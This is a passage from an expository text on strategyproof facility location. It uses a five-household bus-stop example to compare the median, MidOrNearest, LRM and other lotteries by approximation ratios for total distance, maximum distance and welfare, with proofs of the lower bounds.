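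All six measures stay the same when left and right are swapped, so s(a) = r(1 − a). If r(a) never falls as a grows, then the best choice is a = 1/2 and the limit is r(1/2). For two agents, this choice is MidOrNearest. The plain median has its phantom at 0 or 1, depending on the tie-break, so it puts the facility at one end when the two agents are at 0 and 1.

A limit found this way may be far below what any known rule achieves, since it comes from only two profiles. For Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' utilities, Walsh's test gives about 1.06, while the best guarantee Walsh proves for a deterministic rule is 2. For total distance, every point between two agents gives the same sum, so the test gives 1, which excludes nothing. The limit applies to rules that must work for any number of agents, so a council that knows it will receive exactly five reports may be able to beat it.

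### Lotteries, and two ways for them to be truthful

A rule can also choose the location at random. *Random Rank* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which such a rule can be truthful.

A lottery is *universally truthful* if it draws one of several deterministic rules, each of which is strategyproof, so nobody has a reason to lie even if they know the result of the draw. Random Rank, for example, draws a number k from 1 to n with equal probability and places the facility at the k-th smallest report. For the five households, each household's location is chosen with probability 1/5. *Random dictatorship*, which draws an agent and builds at that agent's report, gives the same odds. But each rule that Random Rank can draw is anonymous, while each rule that random dictatorship can draw puts one named person in charge.

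Randomness doesn't always improve the scores. On the street, Random Rank has an expected total distance of 1.48 and an expected maximum distance of 0.63, both worse than the median's. The argument for Random Rank is fairness, because when people live in just two places, its expected location is the average of their positions, wherever those places are. No deterministic truthful rule can always put the facility at that average.

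A lottery is *truthful in expectation* if no agent can reduce its expected distance from the facility by misreporting. Every universally truthful lottery is truthful in expectation, but so are some lotteries that include a rule that rewards lying. Suppose the council tosses a fair coin and uses the mean on heads and Random Rank on tails. If the household at 0.80 reports 1.00, the mean moves 0.04 closer to it. Under Random Rank, its own report has a 1/5 chance of being chosen, which would put the stop 0.20 away instead of at its door, an expected loss of 0.04. Because the coin is fair, the gain and the loss cancel out. With any higher probability of using the mean, the household would gain by lying, so *Random Rank* gives one half as the highest probability that keeps the mixture truthful.

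LRM, a lottery designed to limit the longest distance, also relies on this kind of balance, since it uses the midpoint half the time. Recent work on placing several facilities relies on it too. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (2026) describes a family of lotteries that is equivalent to random dictatorship for one facility, is truthful only in expectation for two or three, and is not truthful even in expectation for four or more.

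Truthfulness in expectation requires more of the council and the households. The council has to keep the result of the draw secret until the reports are in, because a household that knew the coin had landed heads would exaggerate. The households also have to care only about expected distance. Suppose the household at 0.80 minds a walk in proportion to its square, so that a walk twice as long is four times as bad. Reporting 1.00 cuts its squared distance under the mean from about 0.185 to 0.152, which lowers its expected squared distance by about 0.016 after allowing for the coin. The risk of a stop 0.20 away adds back only 0.004. The household would therefore lie under the coin toss, although it would still be honest under Random Rank or any of the phantom rules.

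## When the aim is total distance or total welfare: the median is optimal

If the council wants to minimize the households' total walking distance, the median is the best location on every profile. Procaccia and Tennenholtz treat this as a warm-up question, and the proof is short.

### Why the median minimises total distance

Suppose the number of agents is odd, n = 2k + 1, and the facility moves a distance t to the left of the median. At least k + 1 agents are at or to the right of the median, and each of them is t farther from the facility. At most k agents remain, and each is at most t closer. The total distance therefore rises by at least t. By symmetry, the same is true of a move to the right.

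As the stop moves right along the street from 0.10 to 0.15, it has one household behind it and four ahead, so each metre it moves cuts the total walking distance by three metres. Between 0.15 and 0.20 there are two behind and three ahead, and each metre cuts the total by only one. Past 0.20 there are three behind and two ahead, so each metre adds one. The total therefore falls from 1.35 at 0.10 to 1.20 at 0.15 and 1.15 at 0.20, then starts to rise.

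Agents are easier to pair off when their number is even. If the household at 0.20 moves away, four remain. The outermost two, at 0.10 and 0.80, form one pair, and the inner two, at 0.15 and 0.60, form the other. The two walks in a pair add up to at least the gap between the households, and to exactly the gap when the stop is between them. Any stop from 0.15 to 0.60 is between the two households in each pair, so it gives the minimum total, 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15. If the stop is outside that range, at least one pair walks farther than it has to.

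Every point between the two middle agents is therefore optimal, so the council can choose among the truthful tie-breaks without worrying about total distance.

The median has an approximation ratio of 1 for total distance, so requiring truthfulness does not increase the total. This depends on there being only one facility. Suppose a council places two stops for three households at 0, 0.40 and 0.70. It minimises total distance and chooses the left of two equally good points. The stops go at 0 and 0.40, and the household at 0.70 walks 0.30. If that household reports 0.85 instead, the stops that minimise total distance to the reported locations are at 0 and 0.85, and its walk falls to 0.15. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that for two facilities, no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a ratio much below 3/2 when there are many agents.

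### Total welfare has the same optimum

Utilitarian welfare was 5 minus total distance for the five households, and it is n minus total distance for n agents. The median is therefore optimal for both total distance and welfare, with a ratio of 1 for each. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the general principle that the best solution stays the same if one adds a constant to the objective, multiplies it by a positive number, or flips its sign and maximises instead of minimising.

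Approximation ratios are less robust, because adding a constant to the objective changes them, although multiplying it by a positive number (as in converting kilometres to metres) does not. For a rule that isn't always optimal, the ratio for total distance can therefore be very different from the ratio for welfare.

### Why the two ratios differ for other rules

MidOrNearest, the rule with all its phantoms at 1/2, shows how large the difference can be. If n − 1 agents are at 0 and one is at 1/2, the rule places the facility at 1/2, and the total distance is (n − 1)/2. Placing the facility at 0 would give the minimum total, 1/2. The rule's total is therefore n − 1 times the minimum, or 99 times with 100 agents.

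The total distance under any efficient rule is at most n − 1 times the minimum. If the outermost agents are a distance L apart, those two together walk at least L wherever the facility is, so the minimum total is at least L. An efficient rule puts the facility somewhere between them, so their walks add up to exactly L and each of the other n − 2 agents walks at most L. The total is then at most (n − 1)L.

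MidOrNearest looks much better when measured by welfare. *Nash Welfare and Facility Location* (Lam, Aziz and Walsh, 2023) shows that its ratio for utilitarian welfare is 2 − 2/n. The worst case has n − 1 agents at 0 and one at 1. The mechanism places the facility at 1/2, so each agent has a utility of 1/2 and welfare is n/2, while a facility at 0 would give n − 1.

Their proof moves agents to the ends of the line in steps that never lower the ratio. For example, an agent to the right of both the rule's location and the optimal one can move farther right. This lowers both welfare scores by the same amount, which raises the ratio between them or leaves it at 1. Once both ends are occupied and nobody is in between, the rule's welfare is n/2 and the optimum is the number of agents at the end with more agents, which is at most n − 1.

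To see where the difference comes from, let D be the least possible total distance on some profile and let e be the extra distance that the rule causes. The two ratios are

(D + e)/D for total distance, and (n − D)/(n − D − e) for welfare.

The extra distance e is the same for both objectives. But the optimal total distance D can be arbitrarily close to zero, so even a tiny e can produce a large ratio. The optimal welfare n − D is never below n/2, because a facility at 1/2 is within 1/2 of everybody.

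Suppose 99 households live at 0.499 and one lives at 0.500. MidOrNearest puts the stop at 0.500, so 99 households walk one metre each. If the stop were at 0.499, the best location, only one household would walk one metre. The distance ratio is again 99, even though no household walks more than one metre. The welfare ratio is about 1.001.

Aziz and colleagues prefer welfare ratios partly because distance ratios don't distinguish between rules that behave very differently. One of their examples is the Constrained Median, which has about half its phantoms at 1/n and the rest at 1 − 1/n. It never places the facility more than 1/n from the median, which is 10 metres on a one-kilometre street with 100 households. Here are the worst-case ratios of five rules for 100 agents.

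| Rule | Ratio for total distance | Ratio for utilitarian welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained Median | 99 | 1.01 |
| Evenly spaced phantoms | 99 | 1.21 |
| MidOrNearest | 99 | 1.98 |
| Leftmost | 99 | 99 |

The distance ratio is n − 1 for the phantom rules that guarantee each agent a utility of at least 1/n. If the leftmost phantom is at p, with p at least 1/n, then n − 1 agents at 0 and one at p put the facility at p and produce this ratio. Aziz and colleagues state the result for every rule with that guarantee, which is too broad. The midpoint rule also gives the guarantee, since nobody is more than 1/2 from the facility, but its distance ratio is n/2.

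Walsh found a more severe version of the same problem with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The index is zero when everyone is equally well off, so a rule's approximation ratio is infinite if there is even one profile where perfect equality is possible and the rule doesn't achieve it. This happens with every truthful rule, so Walsh uses ratios of 1 minus the index instead.

A council could also compare these rules by the most extra walking each can cause, rather than by ratios. Golomb and Tzamos (2017), in *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors*, argue for judging rules by this worst-case difference. A designer can then accept a small loss when everyone lives close together in return for a larger gain when they are spread out. For these sums, the difference is also the same whether the council counts distance or welfare. For MidOrNearest it is at most (n − 2)/2,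 which for 100 households on a one-kilometre street is a serious loss of 49 kilometres, or just under half a kilometre each. A ratio of 99 does not show whether the loss is 49 kilometres or 98 metres.

### When some agents count for more

A council can count some reports more than once, as in the example of the household with a wheelchair user. It may want to count people, so that a household of four counts four times, or to give extra weight to elderly residents. If the weights are public, the council can choose a *weighted median*, a point with at most half of the total weight on each side. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* proves that the weighted medians are exactly the points that minimise the weighted total distance.

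Suppose the household at 0.60 has four members and the others have one each. The total weight is 8, with 3 to the left of 0.60 and 1 to the right, so the stop goes at 0.60. The eight people walk 1.55 in total, compared with 2.35 if the stop had stayed at 0.20.

The median remains truthful when households are weighted. A household with a weight of four is equivalent to four neighbours who share an address and always file the same report. Under the median, no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. These four gain or lose together, so the household can't gain by lying. The same holds for weights that aren't whole numbers.

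Shi and Xue (2025), in *Prediction-Augmented Mechanism Design for Weighted Facility Location*, report that a median that ignores the weights can have a weighted total distance of up to W_max/W_min times the optimum, where W_max and W_min are the largest and smallest weights. Suppose two people live alone at 0 and two households of eight live at 1, with each household weighted by its size. The plain median with the left tie-break builds at 0, which gives a weighted total of 16, while building at 1 would give 2. Shi and Xue also call this ratio the best achievable, but on a line that can be true only when the designer is unable to use the weights. With public weights, the weighted median has a ratio of 1.

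The council should take household sizes from a register, not from the form where people report their positions. If the household at 0.60 really had one member but claimed four, the claim would move the stop to 0.60. Weights that depend on the reported position cause the same problem, because a false report then changes the agent's influence as well as its place in the list. Social satisfaction uses such weights, giving extra weight to central residents.

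### What the total leaves out

If the household at 0.80 moves to 1.00, the stop stays at 0.20 and is still optimal, although that household now walks 800 metres instead of 600. The optimal location depends on how many households are on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

Lam and colleagues give an extreme case, with k + 1 agents at 0 and k at 1. The median puts the facility at 0, and nearly half the agents get a utility of zero. If 51 households live at one end of a one-kilometre street and 50 at the other, the total distance is 50 km with the facility at the median and 50.5 km with it at the midpoint. Choosing the median reduces total walking by 1%, but 50 households have to walk a kilometre each, whereas everybody would walk 500 metres to the midpoint. The median minimises the total, but that aim is hard to defend in this case.

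Guo and Zhou (2026), in *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games*, object to rules designed purely for efficiency because they favour majorities and marginalise minorities. They assume that the designer knows which group each person belongs to and gives each group a weight. They aim to minimise the largest weighted total distance of any group. Their Balanced rule places the facility at the leftmost point where the largest weighted count of any group's members at or to the left is at least as large as the largest such count to the right. The rule is truthful, keeps the largest weighted total within twice the optimum, and reduces to the median when there is only one group. Suppose the three households on the left of the street form one group and the two on the right form another with double weight. At 0.20 the largest weighted counts are 3 on the left and 4 on the right. At 0.60 they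 are 3 and 2, so the stop goes at 0.60.

The group weights help because no household can change them by misreporting its position. The council can't instead move the stop farther out whenever the household at 0.80 reports a more distant position, because that would reward exaggeration.

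## When the aim is to limit the longest distance

If the council cares more about the longest walk than about the total, the best place for the stop is midway between the two outermost households, but no truthful rule can always put it there. The median can make the longest walk up to twice as long as necessary. No truthful rule without a lottery has a better guarantee, but a truthful rule with a lottery can limit the expected longest walk to one and a half times the minimum.

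### The midpoint and the factor of two

Let L and R be the positions of the leftmost and rightmost agents, and let c be the midpoint between them. Wherever the facility goes, one of these two agents is the farthest from it. If the facility is at y, the maximum distance is

(R − L)/2 + |y − c|.

The first term is half the gap between the outermost agents, which does not depend on the facility's location. The second is the distance from the facility to the midpoint. The optimum is therefore (R − L)/2, and only the midpoint achieves it. For the five households, the longest walk to the median is 0.60, about 1.71 times the optimum of 0.35.

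Any facility between the leftmost agent, at L, and the rightmost, at R, is at most R − L from every agent, which is twice the optimal maximum distance of (R − L)/2. The median always lies between L and R, so its approximation ratio is at most 2. It reaches this bound when two agents are at 0 and one is at 1. The median puts the facility at 0, a distance of 1 from the agent on the right, while a facility at 1/2 would be within 1/2 of every agent.

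Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that the upper bound of 2 holds for any point between the outermost agents. It therefore covers the leftmost report, a dictator's report and MidOrNearest. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits* (2020) states it for every percentile rule, which picks the report a fixed fraction of the way through the sorted list. None of these rules has a ratio below 2. For example, MidOrNearest places the facility at 1/2 when the agents are at 0 and 1/2, although placing it at 1/4 would halve the maximum distance.

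A facility outside the range from L to R makes the maximum distance more than twice the optimum. A deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a ratio of 2 only if it always places the facility within that range, which is what Pareto efficiency requires. The rule that kept the stop off a blind bend to the left of 0.30 has an infinite ratio, because if everybody lives at 0.10, the optimum is zero but the stop still goes at 0.30. All deterministic rules that are efficient and truthful have a ratio of 2, so the ratio can't be used to choose among them. Walsh remarks that it is the same for the leftmost rule and the median, although few councils would regard the two as equally good.

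### Comparing the rules in metres

The rules do differ in the extra distance they cause, which by the formula above is |y − c|, the distance from the facility to the midpoint. Golomb and Tzamos worked out its worst case for positions between 0 and 1. The figures below are for a one-kilometre street with five households.

| Rule | Ratio | Most extra distance | Extra distance for the five households |
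|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 2 | 500 m | 350 m |
| Median | 2 | 500 m | 250 m |
| Evenly spaced phantoms | 2 | 400 m | 50 m |
| MidOrNearest | 2 | 250 m | 50 m |

Golomb and Tzamos prove that no deterministic truthful rule can keep the extra distance below 1/4 in every case, so none has a better guarantee than MidOrNearest. MidOrNearest is also the only anonymous, efficient and truthful rule that guarantees 1/4. If a rule's leftmost phantom is at p, the rule places the facility at p when n − 1 agents are at p and one is at 1. The facility is then (1 − p)/2 to the left of the midpoint, which is at most 1/4 only if p is at least 1/2. By symmetry, the rightmost phantom can be no further right than 1/2, so all the phantoms must be at 1/2.

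A council that wants to limit the longest walk and has no forecast of where people live therefore has good reason to prefer MidOrNearest to the median.

### Why no deterministic truthful rule beats 2

Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove this with two profiles. Suppose that a deterministic truthful rule has a ratio below 2, and put two agents at 0 and 1. Call the location that the rule chooses 1/2 + ε, with ε at least zero. (If it chooses a point to the left of 1/2, swap left and right.)

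Now put the agents at 0 and 1/2 + ε. The optimum is half the gap between them, 1/4 + ε/2. To keep the longest distance below twice that, the rule has to put the facility strictly between the two agents, which leaves the agent at 1/2 + ε some distance from it. But if this agent reports 1, the reports are 0 and 1, as before, and the facility goes to 1/2 + ε, the agent's true location. The agent therefore gains by lying, so the rule is not truthful.

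Suppose a rule puts the stop at 0.60 on the street when two households report 0 and 1. If the households are actually at 0 and 0.60, the one at 0.60 can get the stop at its own door by reporting 1. A truthful rule must therefore put the stop there when that household reports 0.60. The other household then walks 0.60, whereas a stop at 0.30 would have meant a walk of 0.30 for each.

The proof extends to any larger number of agents by placing all the others at 1/2, so the limit holds even if a council knows how many reports to expect. Both profiles fit between 0 and 1, so the limit is the same on a street with ends. The proof doesn't use phantoms, so it also covers rules that favour particular agents.

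### LRM and its weights

A randomized mechanism can achieve an approximation ratio below 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's Left-Right-Middle (LRM) mechanism picks the leftmost report with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. The maximum distance is twice the optimum if it picks either end and equal to the optimum if it picks the midpoint. The expected maximum distance is therefore 3/2 times the optimum whenever the agents are not all in one place. For the five households it is 0.525, compared with the optimum of 0.35.

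LRM's weights can be derived by giving the midpoint probability m and each end (1 − m)/2. The ratio is then 2 − m, so the designer wants m to be as large as truthfulness allows. If the rightmost agent exaggerates by δ, the right-hand end moves δ away from the agent's home, which adds (1 − m)δ/2 to the agent's expected distance. The midpoint moves δ/2 closer, which saves up to mδ/2. The agent therefore cannot gain from the lie if m is at most 1/2, and LRM sets m = 1/2.

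Other false reports don't help an agent either. If the rightmost agent reports a position further left, both the right-hand end and the midpoint move away from it. An agent between the two ends can only push one of them outwards, which adds at least as much to the agent's expected distance from the facility as the midpoint's move can take away.

At m = 1/2, though, a household can exaggerate without making itself worse off. If the household at 0.80 reports 1.00, the right-hand end is now 0.20 away from it, which adds 0.05 to its expected walk, and the midpoint moves from 0.45 to 0.55, which subtracts 0.05. Its expected walk stays at 0.35, but that of the household at 0.10 rises from 0.35 to 0.45. This seems to me a real weakness of LRM, because people who see no harm to themselves in exaggerating may well do it. Under the median, a lie that doesn't hurt the liar leaves the facility where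 it was, so it can't hurt the neighbours either.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also prove that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. Only the two outermost agents can pull the ends inwards, and if both do so, one's expected gain equals the other's expected loss. The mechanism lacks the stronger property that also rules out lies that help some members of a group and harm none. If the household at 0.10 reports 0.15 and the one at 0.80 reports 0.75, both still expect to walk 0.35, while each of the three households between them expects a shorter walk.

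LRM's truthfulness also depends on cost being exactly proportional to distance. Fotakis and Tzamos (2013), in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions*, note that LRM stops being truthful if the cost is the square root of the distance. Such costs, which rise more slowly as distance grows, are plausible when people cycle or drive longer distances. With square-root costs, the household at 0.60 can report 1.00 and lower its expected cost from about 0.48 to 0.45, because the midpoint moves very close to its home. LRM also fails to be truthful with squared distances, as did the coin toss between the mean and Random Rank.

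A universally truthful lottery would avoid this problem but lose the improvement. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, credit Procaccia and Tennenholtz with showing that such lotteries can't guarantee a ratio appreciably below 2. When two households are so close together that there is almost never a phantom between them, nearly every anonymous, efficient and truthful rule that the lottery might draw places the facility at one household, and the other has to travel the full distance between them.

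### Why no truthful lottery beats 3/2

Procaccia and Tennenholtz's proof for lotteries again moves one agent. Scaled to fit the street, it starts with agents at 1/3 and 2/3. The facility's distances from these two points always add up to at least 1/3, so its expected distance from at least one of them is 1/6 or more. Suppose that point is 1/3.

If the agent at 1/3 moves to 0, the expected distance from the facility to the point 1/3 must still be at least 1/6, because otherwise an agent living at 1/3 would gain by reporting 0. The point 1/3 is now the midpoint between the two agents, who are at 0 and 2/3. The maximum distance is 1/3 plus the facility's distance from the midpoint, so its expected value is at least 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The optimum is 1/3, so the ratio is at least 3/2. Any further agents can be at 1/2, as in the deterministic proof.

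LRM therefore has the best possible ratio, though not the smallest possible extra distance. Its expected longest distance can exceed the optimum by 1/4, as when the outermost agents are at 0 and 1. Golomb and Tzamos reduce this to 1/6, the lowest figure for any truthful lottery, by building at 1/2 with probability 1/3 and running LRM otherwise. But their lottery may place the facility at 1/2 even when everybody asks for it at 0.

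The improvement from 2 to 3/2 also depends on everyone living along a line. For a stop that could go anywhere in a town, Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that no lottery that is truthful in expectation has a ratio below about 1.605. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, show that with enough agents this lower bound approaches 2 as the number of dimensions grows, so in high dimensions a truthful lottery is hardly better than letting one agent decide.

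### Before the draw and after it

The 3/2 limit applies to the expected value of the longest distance. This is the usual, ex-post measure, which takes the longest distance after each possible draw and averages the results. Barak and Talgam-Cohen propose taking each agent's expected distance first and then finding the largest. They call this the ex-ante measure because it describes agents' prospects before the draw.

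On the ex-ante measure a truthful rule can be optimal. Toss a fair coin and build at either the leftmost or the rightmost report. An agent at x, between the two ends, has an expected distance of

(x − L)/2 + (R − x)/2 = (R − L)/2,

whatever x is. All five households expect to walk 0.35. No lottery can make the largest expected distance smaller, because the expected distances of the two outermost agents always add up to at least R − L. The coin flip therefore has a ratio of 1. It is truthful whichever way the coin falls, since both the leftmost and the rightmost rule are truthful.

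Fotakis and Tzamos had already found this lottery as a special case of a mechanism they call Equal Cost, which picks the location so that everyone between the ends has the same expected cost. They proved that this cost is never more than the optimal maximum cost, as long as each extra metre bothers people no more than the one before. The result fails if each extra metre bothers people more. For example, if cost is the square of distance, the household at 0.10 has an expected cost of 0.245 under the coin flip and 0.1225 with the stop at the midpoint.

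Here is how the rules compare for the five households. The first row assumes honest reports, which the midpoint rule does not encourage.

| Rule | Longest walk after the draw | Expected longest walk | Largest expected walk | Expected total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| MidOrNearest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.45 |
| LRM | 0.35 or 0.70, equally likely | 0.525 | 0.35 | 1.575 |
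| Coin flip | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.75 |

Barak and Talgam-Cohen argue that the ex-ante measure suits these lotteries because truthfulness in expectation already assumes that agents judge a lottery by their expected distance. Their argument is consistent, but a council builds a bus stop only once. After the coin flip the stop is at 0.10 or 0.80, and a household at the other end has to walk 700 metres every time it uses the stop. The even chance it had of a stop at its door may then matter little to it. The ex-ante measure makes more sense for repeated decisions. If an office chooses its temperature by a new lottery every morning, each person's average discomfort over a year will be close to the expected value.

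Even the ex-post figure for LRM is an average. The longest walk is either 350 metres or 700, not 525, and 700 is worse than the median's 600. MidOrNearest gives 400 for certain, so it looks like the safer choice for a permanent stop on this street. Its advantage is smaller where everyone lives on one side of the middle. If the outermost households were at 0.10 and 0.40, MidOrNearest would place the stop at 0.40 and the longest walk would be 0.30, compared with an expected 0.225 under LRM.

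LRM matches the coin flip on the ex-ante measure on every profile. Both lotteries give the outermost agents an expected distance of (R − L)/2, and LRM never gives any other agent more than that. LRM also does better ex-post, so the coin flip's advantages are that it is universally truthful and penalizes exaggeration. Under the coin flip, the household at 0.80 adds 0.10 to its expected walk by reporting 1.00.

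### The price in total distance

LRM's expected total for the five households is 1.575, about 37% more than the median's 1.15. The difference can be far larger, because LRM depends only on the two outermost reports. With n − 1 agents at 0 and one at 1, every agent has an expected distance of 1/2, so the expected total is n/2, compared with 1 for the median. The ratio never exceeds n/2, since each agent's expected distance is at most half the gap between the outermost agents and the minimum total is at least the whole gap. The same bound holds for the coin flip.

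For 99 households at one end of a one-kilometre street and one at the other, that raises the total expected walking distance from 1 kilometre under the median to 50 kilometres. The lone household expects to walk 500 metres less, and each of the other 99 expects to walk 500 metres more.

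## When the aim is the welfare of the worst-off person

The person with the longest walk also has the lowest utility. A council that wants to do its best for the worst-off household should therefore put the stop midway between the two outermost ones, exactly as if it were minimising the longest walk. Yet the median's ratio is 2 for maximum distance and unbounded for egalitarian welfare. (Where no source is named below, the calculations are original and not published results.)

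### One optimum, two ratios

Suppose two agents are at 0 and one is at 1. The median builds the facility at 0, so the maximum distance is twice the optimum and the agent at 1 gets a utility of 0. A facility at 1/2 would give everyone a utility of 1/2, so the ratio for egalitarian welfare is 1/2 divided by 0. Moving the third agent to 0.999 avoids the division by zero and gives a ratio of about 500. Walsh uses the profile with agents at 0, 0 and 1 to show that the median's ratio is unbounded, as do Lam and colleagues.

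In this example, the median increases the longest walk from 500 metres to 1,000 metres, so the distance ratio is 2. The welfare ratio is based on the worst-off person's utility, which the extra 500 metres reduce from 1/2 to 0.

Walsh (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions*, points out that the distance ratio emphasises profiles where everyone can be close to the facility, while the utility ratio emphasises those where somebody has to be far away. If two households live at 0.100 and one at 0.102, the longest walk is two metres with the median, when it could be one. The distance ratio is then 2, but the utility ratio is about 1.001.

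Golomb and Tzamos give an example where a factor of 2 matters much more. Colleagues are choosing a time for a meeting, and even with the best choice somebody has to wait three hours. Doubling that wait could be very bad, whereas five extra minutes would be acceptable even if the best choice involved no waiting.

### How the loss grows with the spread

Let L now stand for the distance between the two outermost agents. The best possible egalitarian welfare is 1 − L/2. The median lies between the outermost agents, so nobody is more than L away from it, and the lowest utility is at least 1 − L. The ratio on such a profile is therefore at most

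(1 − L/2) / (1 − L),

and it reaches this value when most of the agents are at one end of the spread and somebody is at the other.

| Distance between outermost agents | Best possible lowest utility | Lowest utility under the median, at worst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | unbounded |

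In every row the worst ratio for maximum distance is 2. The formula holds for any efficient rule, and Lam and colleagues derive the same expression for the rule that maximises the product of the agents' utilities.

The median is much safer if the council knows that everybody lives within a short stretch of the street. If that stretch is at most 500 metres long, the ratio can't exceed 1.5.

The five households span a distance of 0.70, for which the worst possible ratio is about 2.17. The lowest utility among them is 0.65 with the facility at the midpoint and 0.40 with it at the median, so their ratio is 1.625. This is below the worst case because the median, at 0.20, lies slightly to the right of the leftmost household.

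### The distance at which a stop is worth nothing

The utility 1 − d treats a stop one kilometre away as worthless. That is a strong assumption, since many people would rather walk a kilometre to a bus than have no bus. Suppose instead that utility is B − d, where B is the distance at which the stop stops being of any use. The median's worst case still has agents at both ends of the street, and its ratio is

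(B − 1/2) / (B − 1).

If people would walk up to two kilometres, B is 2 and the ratio is 1.5. The same change lowers MidOrNearest's ratio to (B − 1/4)/(B − 1/2).

| Distance at which the stop is worthless | Median's ratio | MidOrNearest's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | unbounded | 1.5 |
| 1.1 km | 6 | 1.42 |
| 1.5 km | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 km | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| 5 km | 1.125 | 1.06 |

Each household walks the same distance in every row. If B were only 500 metres, MidOrNearest's approximation ratio would also be unbounded, because with households at 0 and 0.50 it would give the first a utility of 0 when both could have had 0.25.

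A council can change B without noticing, for example by counting an empty second kilometre as part of the street. This has the same effect on the median's ratio as setting B to 2, but it gives MidOrNearest a much worse result. The middle of the street moves to the one-kilometre mark. All five households live to the left of it, so the rule builds at the nearest one, 0.80, and the longest walk rises from 400 metres to 700.

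### Does "unbounded" condemn the median?

The same problem occurs in graph theory. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few road junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every road. Computer scientists call the chosen junctions a vertex cover. No road joins any two of the remaining junctions, which form an independent set. Minimising the cover is the same as maximising the independent set. But Demange and Paschos (1999), in *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio*, note that a well-known algorithm always comes within a factor of 2 for the cover and has no such guarantee for the independent set. If 50 of 100 junctions would be enough and the algorithm picks all 100, it uses twice as many cameras as necessary, but it leaves no junctions free when it could have left 50.

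Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, describe a measure that avoids this inconsistency. It gives the position of a result between the worst and the best possible one:

(worst − result) / (worst − best).

The best result scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Adding a constant to the objective, or switching from distance to utility, leaves the score unchanged.

For the five households, the longest walk is 0.90 if the stop is at 1.00, the worst location, 0.60 if it is at the median, and 0.35 if it is at the best location. The median therefore scores (0.90 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.35), or about 0.55, while MidOrNearest scores about 0.91.

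With two agents at 0 and one at 1, the median scores 0 on this measure too, because it places the facility at 0, as far from the agent at 1 as the street allows. MidOrNearest never scores below 2/3, a value it reaches with agents at 0 and 1/2. So the choice of where utility reaches zero does not fully explain the median's poor result.

The word "unbounded" still exaggerates the difference between the two mechanisms. On a one-kilometre street, the median can add up to 500 metres to the longest walk and MidOrNearest up to 250, whatever the value of B. That factor of two is a good reason to prefer MidOrNearest if the worst-off household is what matters. A council should take the infinite ratio literally only if a stop at the far end of the street would be useless to somebody.

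### MidOrNearest guarantees 3/2

Lam and colleagues prove that MidOrNearest has a ratio of 3/2 for the usual utility, 1 − d. A short proof starts by showing that the rule gives everyone a utility of at least 1/2. If reports fall on both sides of 1/2, the facility goes at 1/2, so nobody can be more than 1/2 away. If all the reports are on one side, they and the facility lie within the same half of the street.

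The maximum distance under the rule, D, is therefore at most 1/2. Because the rule is efficient, no location could bring the maximum distance below D/2. The ratio is then at most (1 − D/2)/(1 − D), which reaches its largest value, 3/2, when D = 1/2.

MidOrNearest does worst when the agents are at 1/2 and 1. It builds at 1/2, which gives the agent at 1 a utility of 1/2, while a facility at 3/4 would give both agents a utility of 3/4. MidOrNearest is optimal when the agents are at 0 and 1, which is where the median does worst.

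Always building at 1/2 also guarantees everyone a utility of at least 1/2, but its ratio is 2, because if everybody lives at 0, they each get 1/2 when they could have had 1. MidOrNearest builds at 0 in that case. However, its ratio for total welfare is 2 − 2/n, whereas the median is always optimal for total welfare.

### Why no other deterministic rule does better

The two-agent phantom test shows that 3/2 is the limit for anonymous, efficient and truthful rules without a lottery. With the phantom at a, the ratios for its two profiles are

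r(a) = (1 − a/2) / (1 − a) and s(a) = (1 + a) / (2a).

The first rises and the second falls as a moves right. Both equal 3/2 at a = 1/2, so any other phantom makes one of them larger. For example, a phantom at 0.30 gives 1.21 and 2.17.

With more agents, the profile that singled out MidOrNearest for extra distance also singles it out for welfare. If n − 1 agents are at the leftmost phantom, p, and one is at 1, the lone agent has a utility of p, although every agent could have had at least (1 + p)/2. The ratio is (1 + p)/(2p), the same formula as s(a), and it is at most 3/2 only if p is at least 1/2. By symmetry, the rightmost phantom must be at most 1/2, so MidOrNearest is the only rule of this kind with a ratio of 3/2.

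This formula also separates rules that all have a ratio of 2 for maximum distance.

| Rule | Leftmost phantom, five agents | Ratio for egalitarian welfare | Lowest utility for the five households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 0 | unbounded | 0.30 |
| Median | 0 | unbounded | 0.40 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| MidOrNearest | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

The guarantee of the evenly spaced rule weakens as the number of agents grows, because its outermost phantoms move towards the ends of the street. Its ratio is (n + 1)/2 for n agents, or 50.5 for 100 agents, while MidOrNearest has a ratio of 3/2 for any number of agents. Moving MidOrNearest's phantoms to 0.45 would put the stop at the ideal place for these five households, but it raises the ratio to about 1.61. This figure comes from a formula that Walsh proves for rules with all their phantoms at one point.

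Lam and colleagues prove the limit of 3/2 without using phantoms, so it also covers deterministic rules that favour particular agents. Their proof uses the same two profiles and the same lie as the proof for maximum distance, with different arithmetic. With agents at 0 and 1/2 + ε, the best possible lowest utility is 3/4 − ε/2. A rule with a ratio below 3/2 must give the agent at 0 more than two thirds of this value, or more than 1/2 − ε/3. The facility must then be to the left of 1/2 + ε/3, and so to the left of the second agent, who can again gain by reporting 1.

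### Lotteries

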